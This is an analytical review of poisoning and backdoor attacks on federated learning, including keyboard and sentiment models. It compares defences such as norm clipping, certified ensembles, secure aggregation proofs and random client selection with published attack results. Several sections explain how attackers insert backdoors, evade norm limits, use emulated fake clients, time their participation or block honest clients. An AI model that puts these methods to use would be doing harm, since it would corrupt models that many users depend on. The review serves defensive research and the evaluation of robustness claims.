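| FLTrust, Cao and colleagues | 100 | 30 to 100 | all |
| Zeno, Xie and colleagues | 4 per round | 20 | all |
| Loss-based clustering | a separate dataset | 10 | all |
| FedGreed | 5,000 | 10 | all |
| Bant, Molodtsov and colleagues | 100 or 500 | 5 or 10 | all |
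| Filter and server training, Mai and colleagues | 900 | 450 or 1,000 | 20 |

### Keeping a list of models

Without trusted data, a server can't tell which of two equally large groups is honest, but it can keep a model for each. List-decodable learning accepts this and returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is good. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply the idea to federated learning. The server keeps s models, and each round has three steps:

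1. The server picks one model and one client at random. The client trains the model, and the result joins the list as an extra candidate.
2. Every client votes for the candidate with the lowest loss on its own data.
3. The server drops the candidate with the fewest votes.

Let h = 1 − q be the honest share. If honest clients agree on the best candidate, it gets at least a share h of the votes. The last-place candidate among s + 1 gets at most 1/(s + 1) of the votes, so the best one is kept whenever h > 1/(s + 1). Setting s to 1/h, rounded down, is enough. The server needs two models at q = 60% and five at q = 80%.

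The drawback is slow training. A round is guaranteed to make progress only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability h/s. This probability is 20% with two models at q = 60%, and 4% with five at q = 80%. The convergence proof also requires clients' data to come from the same distribution and the loss to have a single, well-defined minimum.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 35 clients, of which 40%, 60% or 80% were malicious. When 60% were malicious, the best model on the list classified handwritten characters with 71% to 73% accuracy under all six attacks, while the median never exceeded 34%. In practice, the server doesn't know which model is best. Liu and colleagues suggest that clients test the list on their own data, but a client without the trigger can't recognise a backdoor this way.

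Only one client trained in each round, but all 35 voted, which would be impossible with ten million phones. A random sample of clients could vote instead, if the honest share of the sample stayed above 1/(s + 1). For q = 60% and a 1% risk of failure over 500 rounds, the Chernoff bound gives a sample of about 1,140 voters with two models on the list. With four models, about 120 voters are enough, but each must download five candidates. Honest phones with different data may also disagree about which candidate is best.

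### Letting separate models vote

A server can instead train many models on separate groups of clients and let them vote on each prediction. A malicious client can corrupt only the models it helped train, and the margin of the vote shows how many such clients the prediction can withstand.

In the simplest version, the server divides all clients at random into G groups and trains one model on each. Suppose G is 100, and for a certain photograph 80 models vote "cat", 15 vote "dog" and 5 vote for other classes. Each malicious client belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. Changing a vote from "cat" to "dog" narrows the margin of 65 by two. Thirty-two malicious clients can therefore reduce the margin only to 1, and "cat" still wins. In general, the prediction is safe from M malicious clients if

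M < (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2.

This is a certificate that malicious clients can't change the answer, no matter what they send, including backdoors, or how often they are the majority in a round. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

Thirty-two clients are a very small share of a large network. If 1% of ten million phones were malicious and the phones were split into 100 groups, each group would contain about 1,000 malicious phones.

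Training each model on a small random group of k clients gives a certificate for a share of the population. A group contains no malicious client with probability of about (1 − q)ᵏ, so attackers can affect at most a share 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ of all possible groups. If "cat" would get a share A of the votes from all possible groups and "dog" a share B, the prediction is safe as long as

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ < (A − B) / 2.

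For A = 80% and B = 15%, the limits are:

| Clients per model (k) | Certified malicious share | Out of ten million phones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 385,000 |
| 50 | 0.78% | 78,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.039% | 3,900 |
| 25,000 | 0.0016% | 157 |

The server can't train a model for every possible group, so it has to estimate A and B from a random sample of groups. With 500 models and a 0.1% chance of error, each estimate needs a margin of almost nine percentage points. For k = 50, this margin lowers the certified share from 0.78% to 0.54%.

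Small groups give strong certificates but weak models, because each model learns from few clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues list an accuracy of 74.2% for a certified ensemble on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. They also consider the ensemble's memory use on clients an obstacle to practical use. With one million parameters per model, 500 models take up two gigabytes, and each prediction requires running all of them.

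Rare participation also conflicts with training each model on a fixed group of phones. Training on 50 phones for 500 rounds, with all of them in every round, means each phone has to return 500 times. If each phone takes part only once, the model needs 25,000 different phones to get the same number of updates, and the certificate covers only 157 malicious phones in ten million.

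## Fixed norm limits and the evidence from realistic populations

Voting among separate models is impractical on a large network of phones, whereas norm clipping uses far fewer resources. The server chooses a length τ, scales any longer update down to τ, and takes the plain average. The limit applies to each client separately, so the server needs no honest majority, trusted data or client histories. τ stays fixed, unlike the clipping level for gradient differences, which shrinks as the model converges.

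### How far attackers can move the model

After clipping, m malicious clients can add at most mτ/n to the average. They also take places that honest clients would have had. If h is the average of the clipped honest updates and a is the average of the malicious ones, the result differs from h by (m/n)(a − h). Neither a nor h is longer than τ, so the difference is at most

2τm/n.

With clipping at τ = 1 and six attackers in a sample of ten, the result is at most 1.2 away from the honest average. The same six attackers could move the median arbitrarily far. Under clipping, each additional attacker raises the limit by 0.2, even once attackers make up half of the sample.

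Over a whole run, attackers who always push in the same direction add at most τ/n for each turn that a malicious client gets. Under random sampling they get about qnT turns, so the total is about

qτT.

The sample size cancels out, because a larger sample contains more attackers but gives each of them less weight. With τ = 1, q = 1% and 1,000 rounds, the total is about 10, whether the server samples ten clients or 100. The smaller sample only makes the total less predictable, with a typical deviation of 1 instead of 0.3. (Strictly, q here is the malicious share of turns, which exceeds their share of devices if attackers manage to take part more often.)

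The final model may differ from what it would otherwise have been by more or less than this total. Honest clients train on the shifted model in later rounds, and their updates may undo the shift or occasionally amplify it.

Suppose honest updates have length 1 but point in such different directions that their average has length 0.2. At q = 1%, attackers add 0.01 per round against an honest contribution of about 0.2, so training continues almost undisturbed. Once q exceeds one sixth, attackers who push in the opposite direction outweigh the honest clients. But in a direction that no honest client's data affect, nothing opposes the attackers, so even tiny pushes can accumulate over many rounds.

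Clipping also reduces the influence of honest clients with unusual data. In the dialect example, a limit of τ = 2 lowers the average of the ten clients from 1 to 0.2, which is still above the median of 0.

### Limits on updates the server cannot see

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In a simple version, clients agree on random numbers that add up to zero, and each client adds one of them to its update. If three clients hold 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 and add 5, −7 and 2, the server receives 6.0, −5.8 and 2.8. The server learns nothing about any single update from these numbers, but they add up to 3.0, the same as the original updates.

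The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all require the individual updates, so they don't work with an ordinary secure sum, which hides those updates from the server. A norm limit applies to each update separately, so an honest phone can clip its own update before hiding it. A malicious phone would skip this step, so the server needs proof that each hidden update is within the limit.

In *RoFL* (2021), every client sends a zero-knowledge proof along with its encrypted update. The proof lets the server verify that the update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. Limiting an update's overall length takes considerably more work than limiting each coordinate, because the client must also commit to the square of every parameter and prove that each square is within a range.

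*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. Suppose an update, rounded to whole numbers, is (3, 4, 1) and the limit on its length is 6. Its squared length is 26, which is 10 less than the permitted 36, and 10 = 3² + 1² + 0² + 0². The client proves that the squares of its three hidden parameters and of these four extra numbers add up to 36. An update longer than 6 would leave a negative remainder, which cannot be a sum of four squares.

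The cryptography works with remainders after division by a large prime, so a client could cheat by making a large update look small. If the prime were 101, an update of 11 would have a square of 121, which counts as 20, and adding 4² would give exactly 36. The client therefore also has to prove that its numbers are too small to wrap around.

A protocol must also complete the sum when a client cheats. According to Ma and colleagues, some earlier protocols, including *RoFL*, abandon the sum when they detect disruption. With 100 clients per round and q = 1%, 63% of rounds contain at least one attacker who could force the protocol to do so. *Armadillo* excludes the cheating client and continues. It needs three message exchanges per sum, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier protocol with 1,000 clients.

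*Armadillo* relies on a committee of clients to decrypt the sum, and fewer than a third of its members must be malicious. This brings back the sampling problem, but in a milder form, because the committee needs at least several hundred members and a random group that large is unlikely to differ much from the population. The members must also be reachable when the server needs them, which is harder to ensure with phones.

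These proofs check an update's length but not its direction. Other recent protocols run more elaborate rules. *PRoVeFL* (2026) splits encrypted updates among several servers, which can then apply rules such as FLTrust. Ma and colleagues doubt that most organisations can run truly independent servers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead lets outsiders check that the server followed the published aggregation procedure, but the server sees every update.

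### Backdoors among 3,383 users

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested norm limits on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each. Each round sampled 30 people. The attackers wanted the model to read the sevens of 30 chosen people as ones. Honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the same kind, so their updates could work against the backdoor.

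Sun and colleagues compared random sampling of attackers with a fixed attack frequency, with either 3.3% of clients malicious (about 112 people) or 0.33% (about 11). With random sampling at 3.3%, about 36% of rounds contain no attacker and 26% contain two or more. With a fixed frequency, exactly one attacker took part in every round, or in every tenth round for the smaller share. The results were similar, with a slight advantage for fixed frequency. This comparison gives little evidence about small samples with many attackers, where random sampling produces rounds with a malicious majority and a fixed frequency does not. At 3.3%, a malicious majority among 30 clients is practically impossible under either method.

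Without a norm limit, an attacker could replace the whole model in a single round by scaling up its update to cancel the averaging. The backdoor was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

Sun and colleagues then tried norm limits of 3, 5 and 10, with one attacker in every round who knew the limit and stayed within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. By the formula above, one attacker among 30 can add 0.1 to the average with a limit of 3 and 0.17 with a limit of 5. A small difference in the limit therefore determined whether the backdoor succeeded, and an operator who doesn't know what attackers are planning has no obvious way to choose a limit that works.

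Adding random noise to every coordinate weakened the backdoor further at the limit of 5, without much harm to accuracy. The idea comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide the influence of any one person's data but normally needs much more of it. The amount of noise used is unclear, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance and the plot gives it as the standard deviation. If the text is right, the standard deviation was 0.16, six times the plot's value.

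Sun and colleagues caution that attackers might do better by planning over several rounds or by searching directly for the worst update within the limit. They report most results only as plots, and all the experiments use one dataset of digits.

### How many phones an attacker could control

Many experiments on robust aggregation assume that 20% or more of the clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million devices.

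They argue that attackers can reach at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, since the latter requires breaking into the phone's software. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), then evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone with such access could make more money through password theft or advertising fraud. An insider at an app company might reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

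The argument against shares of 20% is persuasive for the largest networks, but the two percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts rather than counts of infected phones. The cost depends on the number of devices, not on their share. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million, not counting the expense of running them. The same money buys 1% of ten million phones. For an app with 100,000 users, 1% would cost $25,000. Fake clients would cost even less, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep them out.

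### Accuracy with few malicious clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on the datasets FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase (a collection of shoppers' records). Their introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging, in per cent.

| Dataset | Clients in all | Clients per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
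| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the common belief that a single malicious client can prevent training from converging.

The figures for model poisoning are hard to interpret. A share of 0.01% is 3.4 clients on FEMNIST, half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10, and Shejwalkar and colleagues do not explain how they simulated a fraction of a client. One malicious client among CIFAR-10's 1,000 would be sampled about 25 times in their 1,000 rounds, whereas a true share of 0.01% would be sampled about 2.5 times. They could have simulated this with an attacker who appears at a fixed low frequency, as Sun and colleagues did, but they don't mention doing so. The FEMNIST results are also inconsistent,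 with losses of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning in the introduction, but about 5 and 2 in the results section.

The measure of damage matters even more. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the best accuracy the model reaches during training with and without the attack. Against plain averaging, their model-poisoning attackers multiply the update by an enormous number, and they state that a single such update prevents any further learning. A model destroyed in round 300 therefore still scores the accuracy it reached before then. With three malicious clients among 34,000 and 50 sampled per round, the server has an 89% chance of picking at least one of them in 500 rounds, so most such runs would end with a ruined model.

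The measure has some use, since an operator who saves earlier versions and can measure their accuracy could go back to the best one. But it shows how far training gets before the first attacker arrives, which depends on the sample size. With 1,000 phones per round and 0.01% malicious, an attacker appears about once in ten rounds. The claim that plain averaging is robust therefore does not apply to a server that samples many more phones than the 25 or 50 in these experiments.

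The results for simple defences are stronger. With up to 1% of clients malicious, untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, whether the server used a norm limit, the trimmed mean or MultiKrum. A norm limit needs about as much computation as plain averaging, while MultiKrum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients sampled. Capping the number of examples each client may contribute was also effective against data poisoning.

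In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum were unaffected, but the model with a norm limit lost up to five points. This fits the formula qτT, since small pushes that are harmless over 500 rounds can become noticeable over 5,000.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that the number of clients sampled per round had no noticeable effect, except for model poisoning against plain averaging, which became more harmful as the sample grew. The formula predicts no effect for a norm limit, because n cancels out. The result is consistent with the earlier calculations, in which larger samples prevent malicious majorities, because this test used q = 1%, and a malicious majority among 25 clients would then occur only about once in 10¹⁹ rounds.

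### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and colleagues with backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely have. In one task, attackers trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many aeroplanes but none in that airline's colours, so honest training did little to correct the error.

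The five tasks had between 200 and 80,000 clients, with 10 to 100 sampled per round. The attacks succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, and 0.5% is one client on the smallest task.

To get past a norm limit, the attackers trained on a mixture of ordinary and rare examples and repeatedly pulled their model back to within the permitted distance of the shared one. With a well-chosen distance, this defeated all the defences tested: norm clipping, Krum, MultiKrum, the geometric median and adding a small amount of noise. Krum sometimes helped the attackers, because a malicious update gets full weight if Krum selects it. On CIFAR-10, attackers who could only change their training data also got past norm clipping and the geometric median, but not Krum or MultiKrum.

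In these tests, one attacker took part in every tenth round. In separate tests that varied how often attackers appeared, rarer attackers took longer to succeed but still did if training lasted long enough.

One of the tasks used the same population as the experiment by Sun and colleagues, with 3,383 clients and 30 per round, and the same goal of making the model classify sevens as ones. But the sevens came from old Swedish church records, in a style that the other clients' data lacked. The two experiments therefore made different assumptions about who holds the relevant examples. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving honest clients some of the rare images with correct labels. The attack weakened in all five tasks, but it was still relatively strong when honest clients held half of the rare images.

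Stricter defences also suppressed contributions from honest clients with rare data. When ten honest clients had correctly labelled Southwest images, Krum never selected any of their updates. Adding enough noise to remove the backdoor lowered accuracy on Southwest aeroplanes more than on other images.

This is consistent with the finding that simple defences withstand untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their experiments, and they note that simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor despite the best available defences.

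### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested a coordinated backdoor with shares of malicious clients much closer to the proposed range. The experiments used 3,400 clients for handwritten characters and 5,600 for judging the sentiment of tweets, with 1% of clients sampled per round and 0.1% to 1% malicious. The attackers first train one model that contains the backdoor. Each attacker, when sampled, sends most of the difference between that model and the current global model. The attackers' updates therefore all pull towards the same point, while honest clients' updates diverge because their data differ.

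When 1% of clients were malicious, the backdoor worked on up to 92% of test examples despite a norm limit and up to 89% despite added noise. Krum made the backdoor less successful, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about 25% on average.

Lai and colleagues also derive the minimum share of malicious clients that an attack needs. This share shrinks as the honest updates scatter more, as in the earlier example where the honest average had length 0.2. But their formula replaces a cosine with an approximation that is poor at large angles. If honest updates point 80 degrees away from the direction opposing the attack, the formula gives a minimum of 2.6% with their experimental settings, while the exact cosine gives about 15%.

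When a smaller share of clients is malicious, many of the reported success rates cover only the worst-hit clients. With 0.5% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 86% of examples for the quarter of clients that scored highest on a combination of ordinary accuracy and backdoor success. Averages over all clients were lower. Lai and colleagues rightly argue that averages can hide serious harm to a minority, but selecting clients partly by how well the attack worked on them raises the reported rates.

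The printed formula for backdoor success counts every example the model assigns to the attackers' target class, even those that belong there. A client whose data come almost entirely from that class would show a high rate even if the model had no backdoor. This matters most when clients' data differ strongly, the setting where the paper reports the greatest danger.

In 2026, Mouri and colleagues described an untargeted attack in which each malicious phone works alone. The phone computes an honest update, adds a push in the opposite direction, and uses how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds to estimate how large a push will pass as normal. In their cross-device test, with 50,000 clients and 500 sampled per round, the attack did more damage than earlier ones against almost every defence except FLTrust, which uses trusted data.

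That test assumed 20% malicious clients, or 10,000 devices. Mouri and colleagues agree that an attacker could hardly coordinate so many phones round by round, but argue that malware that needs no coordination could reach them. The real malware campaigns they cite show that hidden infections happen, but not that they reach a fifth of an app's users. The test also did not include a plain average with a fixed norm limit among its defences, so the results are not direct evidence against it.

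### Which disagreements are about the attacker

The table shows the main settings.

| Study | Clients in all | Clients per round | Malicious share | Attackers in an average round | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 30 | 0.33% or 3.3% | 0.1 or 1 | backdoor success |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 to 80,000 | 10 to 100 | 0.5% to 1% | 0.05 to 1 | backdoor success |
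| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000 | 25 or 50 | 0.01% to 10% | 0.0025 to 5 | best accuracy during training |
| Lai and colleagues | 3,400 or 5,600 | 34 or 56 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.03 to 0.6 | backdoor success, partly for the worst-hit clients |
| Mouri and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | 20% | 100 | average accuracy in the last tenth of training |

Shejwalkar et al. and Mouri et al. disagree mostly about what share of clients an attacker can control. A share of 20% is 2,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar et al. consider realistic for model poisoning, and no experiment can show which figure is right for a real network. Evidence on how many phones attackers control would help, but both groups argue from what seems plausible.

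Their measures also differ. If an attack ruins a model midway through training, the best accuracy reflects little of the damage, while the average over the last tenth of training reflects all of it. Scoring the same attacks both ways would show how much of the gap this explains.

Lai and colleagues and Shejwalkar and colleagues both tested norm limits with 0.1% to 1% of clients compromised. Lai and colleagues report successful backdoors, while Shejwalkar and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy. Both can be right, because a good backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact. The main uncertainty is about backdoors at 0.1% and below. At 0.1%, Lai and colleagues still report an average success rate of about 75% among the worst-hit quarter of clients. On handwritten characters, however, a norm limit or added noise could reduce it to under 5%, but ordinary accuracy then dropped by 24%. With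 3,400 clients, a share of 0.1% is only three or four people, so the result may depend heavily on whose data they hold.

A malicious majority is practically impossible in every setting in the table. When these attacks succeed, they use either small changes over many rounds or a single update with no norm limit against a plain average.

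## When participation is not random

The calculations that make a malicious majority look unlikely assume that the server samples malicious clients no more often than honest ones. In practice, the server can choose only among phones that report that they are available, and malicious clients can be available far more often than ordinary phones.

### How a phone gets into a round

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe the process on Google's Android phones:

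1. The phone starts the training software only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as wi-fi.
2. The software contacts the server and reports that it is ready.
3. The server picks a few hundred of the connected phones at random and tells the others when to try again.
4. The chosen phones train and send their updates. Because 6% to 10% drop out, the server typically picks 130% of the number it needs and ignores the slowest.

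The draw in step 3 is random, but it covers only the phones connected at that moment. In a mostly American population, the number taking part varied fourfold over a day. *FedScale* (2021), which uses a week of records from 136,000 users, shows a similar daily cycle and finds that phones do not stay available for long. Operators can add their own conditions, such as the battery level above 80% that *FLINT* (2023) suggests requiring for models that need a lot of computation.

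*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports uneven participation when Google trained a Japanese keyboard model. Training took 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. In that time, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. About 15 million would have contributed if every phone had an equal chance in every round. Phones were more likely to be picked if they were available more often, or when few others were.

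Step 4 also favours attackers, because a malicious phone can skip training and respond immediately. If the server picks 130 phones, 26 of them malicious, and uses the first 100 updates, the malicious share rises from 20% to 26%.

### The malicious share among participants

Let p_B be the chance that a malicious client takes part in a given round, and p_H the chance for an honest one. An average round then has M·p_B malicious participants and (N − M)·p_H honest ones. Maric and Abbas give the resulting malicious share as

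q′ = M·p_B / (M·p_B + (N − M)·p_H).

Only the ratio of the two chances matters. With r = p_B/p_H, the formula becomes

q′ = rq / (rq + 1 − q).

Suppose an honest phone meets the conditions for participating 72 minutes a day, or 5% of the time. An attacker's phone that stays on a charger and wi-fi all day is available 20 times as often. If 1% of all phones are malicious (q = 1%), they make up 0.2/1.19, or about 17%, of participants.

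The sample-size formula for FedRo still works if q′ replaces q. The table shows the sample size it gives for q = 1%, 500 rounds and a 1% risk of failure. It also shows the risk of failure if an operator samples only ten clients, which is enough when r = 1.

| Availability ratio r | Malicious share of participants | Threshold sample size | Risk of a malicious majority in 500 rounds with ten clients |
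|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 17 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 25 | 42% |
| 20 | 16.8% | 45 | 99.97% |
| 50 | 33.6% | 216 | over 99.99% |
| 99 | 50% | none is large enough | over 99.99% |

A server that samples several hundred phones is safe from a malicious majority in every row except the last, but it is less safe from small pushes that add up. Under a fixed norm limit, the total push over a run is proportional to the malicious share of turns, so r = 20 makes it about 17 times as large.

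The malicious share also changes during the day. Suppose 100,000 malicious phones are always available, while available honest phones fall from two million at night to 500,000 in the afternoon. The malicious share then rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. An operator who calculates the sample size from the daily average will sample too few clients in the afternoon.

### Fake clients and rewarded clients

Those 100,000 phones do not have to be real devices. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), one computer running free Android emulators can imitate many clients, which is easier than breaking into real phones because the attacker has no malware scanners to evade. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) treats a laptop running emulators as a practical threat to the training of keyboard models. Kairouz and colleagues note in the survey *Advances and Open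 Problems in Federated Learning* that an attacker with many colluding clients could be present continuously, even though a single client rarely takes part.

Fake clients have no real training data, but they receive the shared model. In *MPAF* (2022), they constructed their updates from that model alone and then scaled them up. On the Purchase dataset, adding 10% fake clients lowered the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean by 32%.

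Even among the available phones, some servers don't pick at random but favour clients that seem likely to speed up training. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the selection method Oort as an example. Oort multiplies the size of each client's dataset by the root mean square of its losses, and lowers the score if the client is slow. A client with 100 examples and a loss of 0.5 on each scores 50, while an attacker with the same number of examples who reports a loss of 5 on each scores 500. The server can't check the reported loss because the data stay on the phone. It can measure speed, but an attacker can use a fast machine. The survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns of the same weakness in selection methods generally.

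Selecting clients by past behaviour has a similar problem. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attackers who gain trust by sending good updates early on and are then selected constantly. It proposes considering both a client's whole record and the last ten rounds in which it took part, but few phones on a large network ever take part in ten rounds.

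### Attackers that choose their rounds

Attackers can also coordinate when they are available. Suppose 1% of clients are malicious and all of them are available in the same one round out of every 20. Each is available 5% of the time, like an honest phone, but in 25 of 500 rounds malicious clients make up 17% of the available clients. With ten clients sampled per round, the risk of at least one malicious majority during the run is about 33%, compared with 0.001% if the attackers were available at random times.

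Researchers disagree about which rounds are best for an attack. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with 50 clients, five per round, while malicious clients mislabeled some of their images. The model could recover if the attack stopped early, so they concluded that attackers do most harm by taking part often in late rounds. In *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods*, Yan, Wang and colleagues concentrated malicious updates in an early phase, when errors can do permanent damage. This did more harm than a constant attack and used fewer malicious clients on average.

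Both findings can be right because the two attacks differ. One puts wrong labels on a single class, a mild disturbance that later honest training can correct. In the other, Yan and colleagues wrote the malicious updates directly to lower accuracy on all classes. With either attack, an experiment with a constant number of attackers can underestimate the harm.

### Blocking honest clients

An attacker who controls part of the network can raise the malicious share by keeping honest updates from reaching the server. At q = 20%, blocking half of the honest clients raises the share to a third and the threshold sample size from 57 to 210. Blocking three quarters of the honest clients raises the share to one half, at which point no sample is large enough.

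Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied a more selective attack that requires no malicious majority. The attacker blocks only the clients whose data teach the model a particular class, for instance to stop a keyboard from learning a minority language. Encryption hides the updates but not who sends them, and the attacker can get the shared model by joining as an ordinary client. The attack works as follows:

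1. After each round, the attacker measures how much the model's loss on the target class has fallen.
2. It credits this improvement to every client that took part in the round.
3. From round 30 onward, it blocks the clients with the highest average credit, and it keeps updating the ranking.

In the tests below, the server sampled 10 clients per round, and 15 clients held examples of the target class. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on that class, averaged over four runs with encrypted traffic.

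| Task | Clients in all | None blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked | 15 blocked | 15 blocked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 71 | 82 |
| Pictures of clothing | 60 | 55 | 38 | 13 | 1 | 50 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 60 | 53 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The attack's success depended mostly on choosing the right clients. By round 30, the attacker had identified ten of the 15 clients in the article task but only about five in the digit task, where the attack did little harm. Accuracy over all classes fell by only about 1% on average, so the operator might not notice the attack. On the clothing task, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value.

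Blocking also makes poisoning more effective. In a digit test with unencrypted traffic and a norm limit, accuracy on the target class was 80% without an attack. It fell to 59% when the attacker blocked seven clients, to 66% when seven malicious clients sent poisoned updates, and to 40% when the attacker did both.

As a defence, Severi and colleagues have the server rank clients in the same way, using its own examples of the class, and sample the most useful clients more often. For one class of articles, accuracy was 87% without an attack, 22% under blocking and 97% with the defence. The defence worked almost as well when the server could see only the sum of the updates.

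But this defence also means that clients can manipulate selection. If the server doubles the sampling probability of 15 out of 60 clients, it draws each of them three times as often as any other client. If 12 malicious clients all managed to get into that group of 15, their share of the draws would rise from 20% to 40%.

Both the attack and the defence depend on the same clients taking part repeatedly. With 60 clients, each took part about five times in the first 30 rounds. On a network of ten million phones, neither side could rank individual clients this way, though an attacker could still block a whole region whose language it wanted to suppress.

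### Attestation and limits on participation

Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so its server can't use account logins to keep out fake clients. Bonawitz and colleagues instead rely on remote attestation, in which Android helps the server verify that a message comes from a genuine device and app. This makes emulators harder to use and gives some protection against compromised phones. Bonawitz and colleagues say it does not address "content farms", where people use uncompromised phones to steer the model.

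Attestation also doesn't limit availability, so a genuine phone that is always on its charger passes the check every time. To get 1% of the turns in a population of ten million, an attacker would need about 100,000 phones with ordinary availability, but only about 5,000 with r = 20. The cost of buying phones therefore provides less protection than it would if the attacker's phones had ordinary availability.

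The operator can limit how often each phone takes part. Google's earlier system did this for privacy, for example by allowing one contribution every six days. Under that limit, a phone could contribute at most seven times during the 38-day Japanese run, in which the average available phone contributed 0.55 times. If 1% of the phones were malicious and all reached the limit, they would still make about 13% of the contributions. A stricter limit would reduce that share, but it would also reduce the number of phones available for each round.

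A server without persistent identifiers can't count how often a phone takes part, so it has to trust the phone's software to respect the limit. Maric and Abbas suggest that the server track participation and cap the weight of clients that take part unusually often. This requires identifiers, penalises honest people who often leave their phones charging, and misses attackers who coordinate which rounds they join but participate at an ordinary rate on average.

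Daly and colleagues describe a newer Google system that largely removes the advantage of phones that are frequently available. Each phone uploads its encrypted training data once, and the server starts training only after it has enough uploads. The computation runs in trusted execution environments, protected parts of the server's processors that let outsiders verify which program is running. For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, then trained for 3,000 rounds, using each upload about once.

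This design also prevents a malicious phone from writing its own update, because the server computes every gradient. The phone can still upload poisoned data, and fake clients that pass the checks can upload many times. Daly and colleagues built the system for privacy and report no tests against malicious clients. They also acknowledge known security limitations in current trusted execution environments.

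### A draw the server cannot steer

So far the server has been honest. A dishonest server may want to read a client's private update, though it has little reason to fill a round with attackers who would ruin its own model. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) considers a server that follows the training protocol but manipulates the selection and colludes with some of the clients. If the server puts one victim in a round with only colluding clients, it can subtract their updates from the secure sum to get the victim's. Even if only 1% of 100,000 clients collude, the server has 1,000 to choose from.

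Lotto takes most of this choice away from the server. It uses a verifiable random function, which turns a client's secret key and the round number into a random-looking number and a proof that others can check. Each key gives only one valid number per round. A round of selection works as follows:

1. The server announces the round number, the population size N and the sample size n.
2. Each client computes its number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and volunteers if it is below 1.3n/N.
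3. The server picks n of the volunteers and sends all of them the list with the proofs.
4. The participants check every proof, confirm that they all received the same list, and stop if anything is wrong.

The factor of 1.3 ensures that enough clients volunteer, but it also lets the server reject some honest ones. At worst, this raises the expected malicious share by a factor of about 1.3. Jiang and colleagues give an example with 200,000 clients, 1,000 of them colluding, and 200 participants. The chance that more than 5% of participants collude is about one in eight million with Lotto, whereas the server could guarantee it without Lotto. In tests with up to 700 clients, Lotto lengthened rounds by at most about 10%.

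Lotto can also replace selection rules like Oort. The server first removes the slowest clients and those with the least useful data, then Lotto draws at random from the rest. With a 20% cutoff for each measure, training reached its target accuracy about as fast as with Oort. A dishonest server could choose to remove only honest clients, so the share it may remove has to be limited. If 5% of clients are dishonest and the server may remove 75% of the population, the dishonest share of the remaining clients can rise to 20%.

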